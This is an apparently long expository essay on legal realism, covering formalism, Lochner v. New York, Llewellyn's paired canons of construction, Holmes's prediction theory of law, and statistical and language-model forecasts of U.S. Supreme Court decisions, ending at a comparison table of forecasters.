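# Legal Realism: Whether Law Is What Judges and Officials Choose, and What That Means for AI That Follows the Law

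## What does it mean to say that judges make policy and call it law?

Legal realism holds that legal rules alone often do not decide cases, so anyone who wants to explain a ruling must also look at the facts, at policy and at the judge. The name refers mainly to a loose group of American lawyers and law professors of the 1920s and 1930s, including Karl Llewellyn and Jerome Frank, though political scientists who count judges' votes have since taken up much of the same subject. The usual opposing view is formalism, which holds that a judge can and should decide a case by applying existing legal rules to the facts, without making policy.

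### What courts decide, and who the judges are

A court has to decide what happened, what the law requires, and what should follow. Lawyers call these questions of fact, law and remedy. Suppose a driver hits a cyclist. Whether the light was red is a question of fact. Whether the driver owes anything if the cyclist had no lamp is a question of law. How much the driver must pay is a question of remedy.

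A trial court hears the witnesses and deals with all of this, sometimes leaving the facts to a jury. The losing side may then appeal. Appellate judges work from the written record rather than hearing witnesses. They mostly accept the trial court's findings of fact and ask whether it got the law right. They usually sit in groups and decide by majority. One of them writes an opinion giving the court's reasons, and a judge who disagrees may write a dissent.

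Some of the law judges apply comes from statutes, which legislatures enact, and some comes from precedents. A precedent is an earlier ruling that lawyers expect later courts to follow unless a court with the authority to do so overrules it, declaring it no longer law. In English-speaking countries, much of the law in fields such as contract developed from precedents alone and is called common law. In the United States, the Constitution ranks above both statutes and precedents, and courts refuse to enforce a statute that conflicts with it.

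Each American state has its own courts, and many states elect their judges. The federal government has a separate system: district courts for trials, regional courts of appeals, and a Supreme Court of nine justices. The president nominates the judges of these courts, and the Senate confirms or rejects them. The Constitution lets them stay in office "during good Behaviour", which in practice means until they die, resign or retire, or, very rarely, until Congress removes them by impeachment. Neither voters nor the president can remove them, so if they are making policy, they are not subject to the ordinary ways of removing policymakers.

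### Formalism, and whether anyone believed it

In *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter (2010) defines formalism as two claims. The first is that law is rationally determinate, meaning that the reasons a judge may legitimately give justify exactly one outcome, in every case or at least in some large and contested class of cases, such as those that reach appeal. The second is that judging is autonomous, meaning that the judge can reach that outcome without drawing on morality or political philosophy. Leiter distinguishes this view from "Vulgar Formalism", the idea that judging is mechanical deduction of the ruling from the rule and the facts. He thinks nobody today cares to defend the vulgar version.

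When the realists wanted a formalist to attack, they usually picked Christopher Columbus Langdell, dean of Harvard Law School from 1870 to 1895, or his younger colleague Joseph Henry Beale. Langdell invented the method of teaching law from reported cases. In the preface to his contracts casebook, he described law as a science made up of a fairly small number of principles, which a true lawyer could apply with constant "facility and certainty". Elsewhere he said that the library was to lawyers what the laboratory was to chemists. His *Summary of the Law of Contracts* states that a promise "in truth" requires the other party to accept it, though people commonly suppose that it is the act of the person promising. Langdell reasons from what a promise is, without considering which rule would suit buyers and sellers.

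Beale was more explicit. Etchemendy, in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality* (2021), sets out the reasons Beale gave in a 1916 treatise for denying that judges make law:

- No sovereign ever gave judges the power to change it.
- If the ruling makes the law, the loser pays for a wrong that was not a wrong when he committed it.
- Courts overrule themselves so often that the law would have flipped back and forth a dozen times in a few years.
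- Where two courts of equal rank disagree, as when Georgia had two supreme courts, there would be no law at all.

Beale held instead that the common law consists of the principles that the legal profession as a whole accepts. On his account, judges lead professional opinion, but professors and practicing lawyers also shape it, and the law changes as that opinion changes. Beale also thought the law was complete, because he found it "unthinkable" that any act in a civilized country should fall outside it.

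Etchemendy identifies four separate propositions in the two men's writings: judges find law and do not make it; the law has no gaps; lawyers can determine the answers to legal questions; and they can do so without help from ethics or social science. A person can accept some of these and reject others, which is easy to miss when all four are called "formalism".

The legal scholar Brian Tamanaha (2010), in *Unsupported Assertions About the Formalist Age*, argues that the familiar story of a "formalist age", which ran from the 1870s to the 1920s and was ended by the realists, is largely false. He collected dozens of statements from the period that sound realist. In 1881, for example, William Hammond, a law school dean, wrote that everyone knew a judge's twenty supporting cases could be matched by twenty on the other side, and that courts had often decided on the general equities before looking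 up their authorities. Tamanaha also challenged anyone who believes the age was formalist to quote its leading jurists saying that law has no gaps and judging is mechanical. Rubin (2011), reviewing Tamanaha's book in *The Real Formalists, the Real Realists, and What They Tell Us*, agrees, and credits Langdell with at most the belief that the common law rests on principles which lawyers can extend by deduction. Langdell did not think that judges actually worked this way, or that the law as it stood was tidy.

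In an abstract reproduced in Legal History Blog's *Leiter on Tamanaha, Beyond the Formalist-Realist Divide* (2010), Leiter accepts that Tamanaha has a prima facie case against the claim that nineteenth-century lawyers generally believed in mechanical judging, or denied that common-law judges made law in new circumstances. But he asks how representative Tamanaha's quotations are, and argues that they do not count against subtler forms of formalism. In a comment under Tamanaha's post, he adds that whether formalism is a good theory of judging does not depend on who held it in 1890.

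Beale's treatise seems to partly meet Tamanaha's challenge. Beale claims that the law has no gaps and that judges only discover it, though he says nothing of mechanical deduction. He also concedes that "the prevailing fashion" was to say that judges make the law, so even the best witness for a formalist age placed himself in a minority. The machine-like judge therefore looks mostly like a caricature, but the belief that the law is complete, and that a well-trained lawyer can find the answer in it, had eminent defenders. That belief is the one that matters for what follows.

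The two camps were also closer than their labels suggest. O'Gorman (2026), in *Saving the Common Law of Contracts from Politics and Codification*, argues that Langdell and Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., the judge whom the realists claimed as their forerunner, both turned to legal science to keep contract law free of political fashion. Yet Holmes also wrote the best-known accusation that a court had decided a case on economics.

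### Lochner v. New York

The accusation comes from a dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Lochner v. New York* (1905). Section 110 of New York's labor law said that no employee should be "required or permitted" to work in a biscuit, bread or cake bakery or a confectionery for more than sixty hours a week or ten hours a day. Neighboring sections dealt with drains, ceilings and washrooms. Joseph Lochner owned a small bakery in Utica. According to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Lochner v. New York*, the authorities arrested him in April 1901 because an employee, Aman Schmitter, had worked more than sixty hours in one week. The trial court fined him $50 for this second offense, with up to fifty days in jail if he did not pay. Lochner mainly argued that the statute was invalid, so the facts in the indictment, even if true, were no crime. The appeals courts therefore had to decide a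 question of law.

Justice Rufus Peckham wrote for a majority of five. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from depriving anyone of liberty without due process of law, and an earlier ruling had held that this liberty includes the right to make contracts. An agreement to buy or sell labor is a contract. States can limit the right to make contracts because they have a "police power" to protect safety, health, morals and the general welfare. The court therefore had to decide whether the ten-hour limit was a reasonable use of that power or an arbitrary interference with liberty.

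Peckham thought New York's limit on bakers' hours plainly failed as a labor law, because bakers are as intelligent as other men and can look after themselves. He then considered it as a health law. Baking might be less healthy than some trades, he reasoned, but it was healthier than others, and almost any occupation affects health a little. If that were enough, legislatures could limit the hours of clerks, lawyers and scientists. He found the link between a baker's hours and wholesome bread "too shadowy and thin" to justify the law. Seven years earlier, in *Holden v. Hardy*, the court had upheld an eight-hour day for miners, but that statute concerned unusually dangerous work and made an exception for emergencies. Peckham ended by suspecting that New York had really meant to regulate hours and had used health as a pretext.

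Justice John Marshall Harlan, joined by two colleagues, accepted nearly all of this framework but reached the opposite result. He argued that a court may strike down a statute only if it is plainly and palpably beyond the legislature's power, so the statute stands if there is room for an honest difference of opinion. To show that there was, he quoted medical writers on flour dust, inflamed lungs and bakers who seldom lived past fifty.

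Holmes dissented alone, in a few paragraphs. He wrote that the majority had decided the case on "an economic theory which a large part of the country does not entertain", by which he meant laissez-faire, and that the Fourteenth Amendment "does not enact Mr. Herbert Spencer's Social Statics". Spencer, an English philosopher, had argued in that book that people should be left free so long as they leave others equally free. Courts had already upheld Sunday closing laws, usury laws, bans on lotteries and compulsory vaccination, all of which limited the same liberty. Holmes said that he had not made up his mind about the economic theory and that his opinion of it was irrelevant.

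Holmes's dissent says partly that the law did not settle the case and that the majority decided it on politics. But Holmes also had a legal rule, that a statute stands unless any rational and fair person would have to admit that it infringes fundamental principles of the country's law. Under that rule the case was easy and the majority got it wrong. Yet he wrote that general propositions "do not decide concrete cases", and that rulings depend on a judgment or intuition too subtle to state as a premise. He noticed the tension, and claimed only that his proposition would carry the court "far toward the end".

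The Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, still defends the majority. Its *Lochner v. New York* argues that large unionized bakeries lobbied for the hours limit against recent immigrants who competed by working longer. It points to odd exemptions, such as the one for pie bakeries, which the statute confirms by including them in its section on drains but not in its section on hours. If this history is right, Peckham's suspicion was sound. Holmes's objection would still apply, though, because people with different economic views would also disagree about whether the Constitution forbids a legislature to favor one group of bakers over another.

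### Three claims that need different evidence

"Judges make policy and call it law" combines three claims: that legal rules do not settle every case, that judges decide the remaining cases on policy grounds, and that their opinions conceal this. Each could be true without the others. A judge might ignore a clear rule for policy reasons, or might say openly that the rules did not settle the case and that she was choosing the outcome.

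To show that the rules leave a case open, one has to use accepted legal sources and methods to justify two opposite rulings, neither of which a competent lawyer can fault. Disagreement among judges is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the five judges on New York's first appellate court voted for Lochner, as did three of the seven on its highest court and five of the nine on the U.S. Supreme Court. Lochner won, although eleven of the twenty-one appellate judges thought the statute valid. One would expect such a split if the question had no answer, but also if it had one that was hard to find. Etchemendy presses this point with an example adapted from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in which a statute bans vehicles from the park and someone brings in a bicycle. Even if judges agonize over the case, the claim that the statute covers bicycles may have been true or false before they ruled.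 He thinks the realists' arguments establish only that lawyers of ordinary ability cannot know many of the answers, though he grants that for practical purposes this leaves most of realism intact. Published opinions also make the law look more open than it is, because people seldom pay to appeal a case that the rules plainly settle.

The claim that judges fill the gap with policy is causal, so supporting it requires comparing judges who face the same law and similar facts but hold different views. Courts that assign cases by lot allow this comparison, as do experiments in which judges all read the same file. *Lochner* alone cannot support the claim. Peckham had also dissented when the court upheld the miners' eight-hour day, so he was consistent, but either a firm legal theory of free contract or a firm preference for laissez-faire would have led a judge to cast the same two votes. The informative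 cases are those in which a judge's reading of the law and a judge's politics favor different outcomes. Judges may also fill the gap with something other than politics, such as the customs of a trade or a sense of what is fair between the two parties. Leiter denies that political influence on judges was ever the realists' distinctive theme.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, quoted in Scordato (2012), states the claim of concealment bluntly when he says that, to the realist, rules are "vehicles of ex post legitimation" for decisions that judges reached without regard to them. Evidence for this claim would have to show a mismatch between the reasons in the opinion and whatever moved the judge. Drafts, private papers, or admissions like Hammond's could show it. So could a finding that a list of who sits on a court predicts its later rulings better than the doctrine it announces. The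 judge need not be lying, since she may sincerely believe the reasons she wrote down afterwards. *Lochner* is an awkward example of concealment because Peckham, though he denied that the court was "substituting the judgment of the court for that of the legislature", openly weighed the dangers of baking and worried about where such laws would end.

How much of this is true matters to anyone who wants to obey the law. Early in 1905, a law-abiding baker in Utica sent his men home after ten hours, because New York's highest court had upheld section 110. On April 17 five justices of the U.S. Supreme Court released him from the limit, though the text of the statute and the Fourteenth Amendment had not changed. On Beale's view a court could not change the law by ruling, so either the limit had always been void or it was still valid and the justices were mistaken. That view would have been little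 help to the baker, who had no way to know beforehand which court was right. A realist who treats a statement of law as a forecast of what courts will do would say that the law had depended on five votes. In 1937 one justice changed his vote and the Court upheld a minimum wage for women in *West Coast Hotel Co. v. Parrish*. Milestone Documents' *Oliver Wendell Holmes, Jr.: Dissent in Lochner v. New York* notes that the Court has never expressly overruled *Lochner*. If the rules don't settle cases like these and officeholders' views do, then someone who promises to obey the law may be promising, at least in those cases, to obey the people who apply it.

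## How can the same legal sources support opposite rulings?

Langdell and Beale thought that a well-trained lawyer could find the answer to a legal question in past cases. The realists replied by using the methods such lawyers learn to reach two different answers to the same question. Karl Llewellyn, a professor at Columbia Law School, developed this argument in the most detail, first for precedents and later for statutes.

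### One precedent read two ways

A precedent binds later courts only on what it "holds", so its effect depends on how lawyers work out the holding. In *The Bramble Bush*, Llewellyn (1930) taught new law students two accepted ways to do this. On the strict view, a court can decide only the dispute in front of it, so a later judge may go back to the facts of the old case and disregard whatever the court said beyond what those facts required. At the extreme, Llewellyn joked, the rule applies only to "redheaded Walpoles in pale magenta Buick cars". On the loose view, the earlier court settled every point on which it chose to rest its decision, however broadly it put the point, and a later judge may apply its words to quite different facts.

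Lawyers can read *Holden v. Hardy*, the 1898 ruling on Utah's eight-hour day for miners, strictly or loosely. Read strictly, it covers only dangerous work like mining, under a statute with an exception for emergencies, so it does not support New York's limit on bakers' hours. Peckham distinguished it on roughly these grounds in *Lochner*. But the justices in *Holden* also reasoned more generally that mine owners and their workers do not bargain as equals, and that federal courts cannot review a legislature's judgment that long hours harm health if there are reasonable grounds for it. A loose reading treats this reasoning as the rule, and the medical writers Harlan cited on flour dust are then enough to uphold the bakers' law. Neither reading misstates the case, and no accepted rule of precedent required the justices to choose one over the other.

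Llewellyn observed that judges use the strict view to get rid of unwelcome precedents and the loose view to build on welcome ones, sometimes in the same opinion. He considered both views respectable, but said the strict one takes more skill to apply, so weak judges have more trouble escaping old mistakes than strong judges do.

The realists claimed that judges still have a choice after obeying all the accepted constraints. This is stronger than the claim that judges can choose, which proves little, as Etchemendy points out. A teacher marking an arithmetic test could choose to read "+" as "add on Tuesdays, otherwise subtract", and nobody concludes that arithmetic has no fixed answers. In Llewellyn's version of the realist claim, deduction shows only what follows from a given premise. If the sources also supply a premise of equal authority that leads to the opposite ruling, the judge has to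 choose between them, because logic cannot settle which one to use.

### Paired canons

Judges who interpret statutes rely on rules of thumb called canons of construction. *Remarks on the Theory of Appellate Decision and the Rules or Canons* (Llewellyn, 1950) lists 28 pairs of opposing canons in two columns, headed "Thrust" and "But Parry", and cites cases or treatises for both sides.

A Virginia statute that came before the state's highest court in *Tate v. Ogg* (1938) shows how the pairs work. In simplified form, the statute made it unlawful to let a horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep or goat run at large on enclosed land. If a man's turkeys get into his neighbor's field, the owner's lawyer can cite the canon "Expression of one thing excludes another", because the legislature named six kinds of animal but not turkeys. The neighbor's lawyer can answer with the parry that the language "may fairly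 comprehend many different cases" and mention only some of them as examples. The owner's lawyer can then say that "A statute cannot go beyond its text". The neighbor's lawyer can reply that "To effect its purpose a statute may be implemented beyond its text", since the purpose was presumably to protect crops, which turkeys eat.

The court applied the exclusion canon and left turkeys outside the statute. Llewellyn would have asked why it preferred that canon to its opposite. He thought a lawyer has to "sell" a reading by means other than the canon, mainly by showing that it makes good sense of the situation and that the words allow it.

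The list is less damaging than it looks, though, because many of the pairs are a rule and its exception. Under one canon, courts must give effect to plain language. Under its parry, they need not do so when the literal reading would be absurd or would defeat the statute's manifest purpose. A judge can follow both, just as a driver can follow both a speed limit and its exemption for ambulances. Lawyers may still argue over whether a result is absurd, but often the answer is clear. Some parries are also much weaker than the thrusts they answer. For example, it is hard to read a list of six animals as mere examples when the statute has no word such as "including".

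### Paper rules, hunches and concepts

If legal sources allow more than one ruling, something else has to explain why courts decide as they do. Llewellyn distinguished paper rules, which lawyers find in statutes, opinions and textbooks, from real rules, which are regularities one finds by watching what courts do. *Legal Realism and 'Working' Rules* (2022) quotes his complaint that the phrase "rule of decision" conflates a "practice of decision" with a "rule for decision", which may not coincide. It also records his observation that lawyers expect "a good paper justification" for any ruling, however appealing it is on the facts, so paper rules still matter on this account.

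Another realist, Herman Oliphant, gave an example in 1928. Courts had disagreed on whether a promise not to compete was binding, and their opinions did not explain the difference. Oliphant looked at the facts and found that courts tended to enforce the promise when the seller of a business had made it to the buyer, and to refuse when an employee had made it to an employer. A lawyer who knew this could predict the next case better than one who knew only the doctrine.

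Hutcheson (1929), a federal trial judge in Texas for eleven years, described in *The Judgment Intuitive* how he decided cases. He decided plain cases more or less offhand, by rule of thumb. In a difficult case, he studied all the material, brooded over it and waited for a hunch, an "intuitive flash of understanding" that connects question and decision. He then wrote the opinion, which he called the "apologia" for the decision. In one patent case, the parties disagreed on whether a device was an invention or merely a mechanical advance. Hutcheson announced from the bench that he would wait for his hunch. The hunch favored the patent, and his opinion defended that result so well that both sides accepted it.

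This is one judge's account of his own thinking, and it does not rule out that the law shaped his hunch, which came after he had read the briefs and authorities. A chess master can likewise see a good move before working out why it is good. Ralli (2025), in *Skilful legal judgment and varieties of intuition*, treats intuition as a skill that repeatedly guides a person to the right path. If that is right, a judge's hunch may be partly a product of legal training. Still, Hutcheson's account suggests that an opinion should not be read as a record of how the judge reached the decision.

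In "Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach" (1935), the lawyer and philosopher Felix Cohen attacked the concepts that judges use in their opinions. Hasnas, in *Where Is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?*, calls it perhaps the most entertaining law review article ever written. Cohen's article opens with a German jurist's dream of a heaven for legal theorists, with a machine that splits a hair into 999,999 equal parts.

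Cohen's main example was *Tauza v. Susquehanna Coal Co.* (1917). A Pennsylvania company with a sales office in New York argued that nobody could sue it there. New York's highest court asked where the corporation was and decided it was in New York. Cohen objected that nobody has ever seen a corporation. Its offices, shareholders and customers are in various places, and there is no further fact about where the corporation itself is. In his view, saying that people could sue the company in New York because it was there used the conclusion as a reason for itself. A court that wanted the opposite result could just as easily have said that the company was in Pennsylvania. Cohen wanted the judges to ask how hard it would be for the plaintiff to sue in another state, and for the company to defend itself in New York.

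Such concepts are not always so empty. The New York court also pointed to the company's office, its salesmen and its steady flow of orders. Once courts treat facts like these as the test, "present in the state" becomes useful shorthand that lawyers can apply to other companies. Cohen's criticism is strongest where judges rely on such a concept before anyone has settled the test.

### How much of the law is open?

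These arguments could support the sweeping claim that accepted sources and methods never or hardly ever settle a case, or a much more modest claim. Hart attributed something like the sweeping claim to the realists, but Green (2013), in Jotwell's *The Real Legal Realism*, argues that he misread them. In *The Theory of Rules*, begun in 1938 but published only in 2011, Llewellyn repeatedly insists that rules often tell judges how to decide. He blamed the contrary impression on scholars' habit of studying appeals. Felix Cohen also rejected the sweeping claim in print. Jerome Frank sounded as though he accepted it, but Green thinks that even he probably had other things in mind.

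Leiter has long defended the modest reading. On his account, the realists mainly claimed that judges respond primarily to the facts of a case, and to what seems fair or commercially sensible on those facts, rather than to legal rules. These responses often follow patterns, as in Oliphant's cases, because judges share a training and a culture. Llewellyn, Oliphant and Cohen stressed the shared patterns, while Frank and Hutcheson gave more weight to the individual judge. Leiter also holds that the realists considered the law indeterminate mainly in litigated appeals.

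Llewellyn wrote in a 1950 article that "there is always more than one available correct answer", but he immediately added that the choice is frequently almost automatic. He also said that a technique is correct only when the judge uses it to serve what she honestly sees as the sense of the situation. He thought that in about six appeals out of ten, that sense is so clear that fitting the authorities to it takes almost no effort. Benjamin Cardozo, a leading appellate judge, had gone further in 1924 and said that the rules "predestined" the result in 90% of cases. Both figures look like experienced guesses rather than counts, but neither man thought that most appeals could easily be decided either way.

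Easy cases test whether the same sources can always support opposite rulings. Suppose a hog, rather than a turkey, gets into the neighbor's field in Virginia. The exclusion canon and its parry now give the same result, as do the text and purpose. The owner's lawyer could argue that a tame hog is more of a pet, but any competent colleague would fault the argument.

A defender of the sweeping claim can reply that this makes judges predictable without making the law determinate. Perhaps they would all rule against the hog's owner because they share a sense of what is reasonable, and the statute has no effect on their ruling. Answering this requires cases in which the rule conflicts with the judge's sense of the situation and the judge follows the rule. Llewellyn conceded that there are some, writing that courts occasionally have to conclude that the law as given "will not allow the sensible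 result". Such cases are hard to reconcile with the sweeping claim, but they fit Leiter's reading, since judges who respond mainly to the facts may still find a rule they cannot get around. Whether judges respond mainly to the facts in the remaining cases is an empirical question that the realists' examples do not settle.

### Do judges choose canons sincerely?

Even if canons come in opposed pairs, a judge may choose between them by honestly asking what the words mean. In *Traditional and Computational Canons* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), Martínez tested whether judges do this. He collected 180 real disputes in which a court claimed to follow a text's plain meaning and preferred one interpretive tool to another. In 140 of them, the court relied on a canon from one of seven of Llewellyn's pairs, with ten cases for each side of each pair. Another 20 depended on dictionaries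 and 20 on judicial authority.

Martínez then recruited 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people. Each read the legal text and relevant facts from eight of the disputes and said how the text applied. One question was whether the Virginia statute covered a turkey. Martínez reasoned that if judges used canons only as cover for policy, their rulings should not consistently match the reading most people gave.

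| | Lawyers | Non-lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Average share who chose the more popular reading | 77.3% | 74.7% |
| Disputes in which at least two-thirds agreed | 132 of 180 | 127 of 180 |
| Disputes in which the court sided with the majority | 143 of 180 | 139 of 180 |

The canons therefore don't produce random results, though in 48 disputes fewer than two-thirds of the lawyers agreed on a meaning that a court had treated as plain. Lawyers mostly agreed with courts that relied on the exclusion canon, but on average fewer than half agreed with courts that used *ejusdem generis*, the canon that general words at the end of a list cover only things like those listed.

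Martínez concludes that judges mostly make a sincere but imperfect attempt to find the plain meaning. The match between courts and lawyers does not prove this by itself. Courts would side with the majority of lawyers in 143 of 180 disputes even if about two-fifths of rulings followed policy preferences that happened to match the majority reading half the time, as long as the rest always followed that reading. Martínez's better evidence comes from lawyers who had no stake in the outcome and could win money for accurate predictions. Where there was a clear majority, these lawyers predicted it correctly 77.6% of the time, while courts matched it in 86% of disputes, so honest error could account for the courts' misses. A further check, which relied on prompting language models, found no significant difference in the political direction of rulings between judges of different leanings.

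The sample leaves out opinions in which the court admitted that the text was ambiguous, which is where a realist would most expect policy to matter. Martínez also notes that the Supreme Court chooses its own cases, so the justices could favor policies by picking disputes where the plain text already supports the result they want. The study also can't show whether a canon led the judge to the reading. The judge may have honestly read the words as most people would and added the canon afterwards to justify that reading.

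## Is law a prediction of what courts will do?

If the same legal sources can support opposite rulings, a client may learn more from a prediction of what the court will do than from a statement of the rules. Holmes went further and said that such predictions are the law. He set out this view, now called the prediction theory, in *The Path of the Law* (1897), a speech he gave at Boston University's law school while he was a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts.

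### Holmes's argument

Holmes argued that people pay lawyers to tell them when judges are likely to direct the force of the state against them. Lawyers base these predictions on old cases, statutes and treatises. They leave out facts that they expect to make no difference to the court, such as a client having worn a white hat when he made a contract. On this account, general rules summarize the predictions so that they are easier to remember, and a legal duty is a prediction that a court will make a person suffer in some way if he does, or fails to do, a certain thing.

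Holmes thought that words like "duty" and "right" led students to confuse law with morals, so he told them to look at the law as a bad man would. The bad man does not share his neighbors' ethics, but he wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. He wants to know what the courts of Massachusetts or England are likely to do, not whether scholars can deduce a rule from reason or ethics. Holmes said he largely agreed with the bad man, and that by law he meant "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious".

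A bad man who has to pay $100 for doing something doesn't care whether the state calls it a fine or a tax, unless the law attaches a further consequence to one of them. Holmes could think of only two such consequences, both minor. Courts will not enforce a contract to do a prohibited act, and a wrongdoer who pays all the damages for a joint wrong cannot recover a share from the others.

Holmes said the same of contracts: a duty to keep one is a prediction that a court will order damages for breaking it, and "nothing else". Suppose a merchant promises to sell 100 tons of coal at $5 a ton, and the market price then rises to $7. If he fails to deliver, the buyer has to pay $200 more for coal elsewhere, and a court will order the merchant to pay that $200. If someone in a hurry offers him $8 a ton, he can accept, pay the damages and still come out $100 ahead. On Holmes's view, he then owes nothing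 more under the law, since he promised either to deliver or to pay. Holmes found support in Sir Edward Coke, a seventeenth-century English judge. Coke had objected to a suit to make a man grant a lease he had promised, because the man had meant to keep the choice of paying damages instead.

Holmes admitted that Coke went further than modern courts would. He also admitted that courts sometimes order a person to do something and jail him if he refuses, and that it makes sense to speak of a duty in those cases. He treated these cases as exceptions and left criminal law out of the argument.

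The legal philosopher David Luban, in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer* (1997), objects that "obey or pay" misdescribes what courts do even in private lawsuits. Courts sometimes add punitive damages to compensation when a company has calculated that paying would be cheaper than obeying. A prediction of what courts will do has to include those damages, so Holmes's own method counts against his "nothing else". But American courts generally refuse punitive damages for a plain breach of contract, so the coal merchant is less likely to face them than a manufacturer who knowingly sells a dangerous product.

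### A definition of law, or advice to students?

Holmes may have been defining law, or only advising students on how to study it. His phrase "what I mean by the law" sounds like a definition, but he was speaking to law students, and Luban counts at least ten places where he reminds them that his subject is the study of law. Holmes also called the law "the witness and external deposit of our moral life", and asked his audience to imagine, only for the moment, that they were indifferent to greater things.

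As a definition of law, the theory has difficulty with wrong predictions. Early in 1905, a good lawyer in Utica might have predicted that the Supreme Court would uphold the ten-hour limit for bakers. If the law was that prediction, the limit was the law until April 17, when the Court struck it down. If the law was whatever the Court was going to do, the prediction was only a belief about the law, and it was mistaken. Holmes's wording favors the first answer, but his bad man would care about the second because he has to live with the ruling. The theory avoids this problem if it is taken as advice, since a student can learn a lot by asking what courts will do without settling what law is.

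Mark Strasser, in *Holmes on Law and Morality* (2006), reads the bad man as a teaching device. An observer can't tell whether a shopkeeper pays his debts because of the law, his conscience or his customers' opinion of him. Holmes gives the bad man no conscience or concern for reputation so that students can see what the law adds.

Luban still thinks that it is bad advice. A man who cares only about consequences would first ask how likely he is to get caught. When Luban wrote, American tax authorities audited about 2% of returns at random, and safety inspectors visited fewer than 4% of workplaces a year. A lawyer who is asked what the safety law requires and answers with the odds of an inspection has explained how to evade the law. Holmes's bad man ignores those odds and asks only what a court would do if the case came before it. He then obeys or pays, which makes him fairly law-abiding. Strasser's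 reading explains why Holmes left out the neighbors' opinion, but it explains less well why he left out the inspector, who is part of the legal system.

Luban also argues that readers have projected the ideas of later realists, including Jerome Frank and Felix Cohen, back onto Holmes. In his view, the prediction theory does not depend on the bad man, because forecasting courts might still be the way to find out what the law requires even if everyone had a moral duty to obey it. The bad man also has no special interest in courts, since a judgment that no sheriff will bother to enforce cannot hurt him. Luban then argues that Holmes's best points are narrower than his slogans. These points are that many private-law rules give a choice between obeying and paying, and that courts judge conduct by outward signs rather than private intentions. A lawyer could accept both without thinking that judges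 decide by temperament.

A common objection to the prediction theory is that it makes no sense for the judge. Cohen wrote in 1937 that a judge with a legal question is not trying to predict his own behavior. Hart made the same objection, as did Luban in four earlier publications. Luban now thinks it doesn't apply to Holmes's version of the theory. Holmes described the law reports, which judges write, as collections of prophecies, and he thought that even the highest courts had sometimes floundered. On this reading, a judge predicts where the law is heading, and later judges may prove him wrong. Luban still rejects the theory, because a judge who decides this way chooses the view that is likely to prevail instead of asking what is right.

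This reading relies heavily on one metaphor, and Holmes does not say that judges should decide cases by forecasting later judges. The realists also had grounds for seeing Holmes as a skeptic. In the same speech he said, "You can give any conclusion a logical form", and argued that behind the form lies a judgment about competing policies, often unconscious. Luban's argument about the bad man is stronger than his argument about how judges decide.

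### From courts to officials

A theory that defines law only by what courts do has trouble explaining the sheriff who does not enforce a judgment. Llewellyn extended the theory to officials in general in *The Bramble Bush*. In a passage that a law blog reprinted as *What Law Business is About* (2007), he lists judges, sheriffs, clerks, jailers and even lawyers, and says, "What these officials do about disputes is, to my mind, the law itself." Lawrence Douglas, in *Eyes Scratched In* (2019), quotes another remark from the book, that rules alone "are worthless".

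Llewellyn knew that some law has little to do with disputes. A rule that everyone must use the same tax form is for convenience, and a rule that elevator shafts must be fenced is meant to prevent injuries. But he thought that in these areas, too, what officials will do matters most. People can predict this because officials behave with some regularity. Llewellyn compared precedent to habit, since an official who follows precedent repeats what he or his predecessor did in similar circumstances. Where the prediction is uncertain, the lawyer also has to get the official to do what the client wants.

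Holmes had identified law with predictions of what courts will do, whereas Llewellyn's statement identifies it with what officials actually do about disputes. A wrong prediction is then a mistake about the law. But officials also can't break the law in handling a dispute, because whatever they do about it is the law. If jailers routinely hold prisoners for a month after their sentences end, Llewellyn's statement implies that the law allows the extra month.

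In the 1951 edition, Llewellyn called these "unhappy words" and at best a very partial statement of the truth, because part of the law's job is to control officials. He therefore dropped the sentence as a definition but kept the advice to watch what officials do. According to Green's review in Jotwell, Llewellyn took a more careful view in *The Theory of Rules*, where he counted a rule as law if it regularly determined official decisions, even if it failed the officials' own stated tests of what is law. On this view, the jailers' custom still seems to be law, provided they follow it regularly.

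### How well can anyone forecast the Supreme Court?

Forecasting matters more to Holmes's theory than to most others. If law is only what people predict courts will do, poor predictions leave the law with little meaning, as the Cornell law professor Edward Stiglitz points out in *The Predictable Court* (2026). Researchers have mostly tested forecasts on the U.S. Supreme Court, which reviews lower courts' rulings and either affirms or reverses them.

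In 2002 Theodore Ruger and three colleagues compared a statistical model's forecasts of court decisions with those of 83 experts, 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers. They published the results in 2004. The model used six facts about each case: which lower court it came from, the area of law, what kind of party was on each side, whether the lower court's ruling was liberal or conservative, and whether the party appealing made a constitutional claim. It did not use the legal arguments in the briefs. The experts forecast only cases in their own fields. All the forecasts were made before the lawyers argued in court. The model and the experts did about equally well at predicting individual judges' votes, but the model got 75% of case outcomes right and the experts 59%. Taking the majority view of the experts on each case raised their score to 66%.

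Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2017) predicted decisions from 1816 to 2015 with a random forest, a method that combines the predictions of many simple decision trees. They predicted each term using only data from earlier terms, and got 72% of votes and 70% of case outcomes right.

Percentages like these are less impressive than they look, because the Court chooses its cases and tends to choose rulings that the justices think are wrong. In the 2024–25 term, guessing "reverse" every time would have been right in 73% of cases. Stiglitz ran versions of both older models on that term, and neither did much better than that. Ruger's got 72% of cases right, and the random forest got 75%, or 73% when it used only what was known by the time of argument.

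Stiglitz built his own forecaster by further training a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, on the Court's cases. His data begin in 2010, when Justice Elena Kagan joined, and cover about a thousand decisions and nine thousand votes. For each case he collected the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the transcript of oral argument. Other language models extracted features from these, such as the likely effects of adopting one rule over another, and how often and how critically each justice questioned each side at argument. He excluded outside commentary and the date of the decision. He trained the model on the terms from 2010 to 2023 and tested it on the 2024–25 term, so that it could not learn that term's tendencies from other cases in it. The model estimates the probability that each justice will vote to reverse, and repeated simulations turn those estimates into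 a forecast for the case.

| Forecaster | Terms | Votes right | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruger and colleagues' model | 2002–03 | 67% | 75% |
| Ruger and colleagues' experts | 2002–03 | 68% | 59% |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 1816–2015 | 72% | 70% |
| Always guessing "reverse" | 2024–25 | 65% | 73% |
| Crowd on the website FantasySCOTUS | 2024–25 | about 80% | 76% |
| Stiglitz's model | 2024–25 | 74% | 82% |

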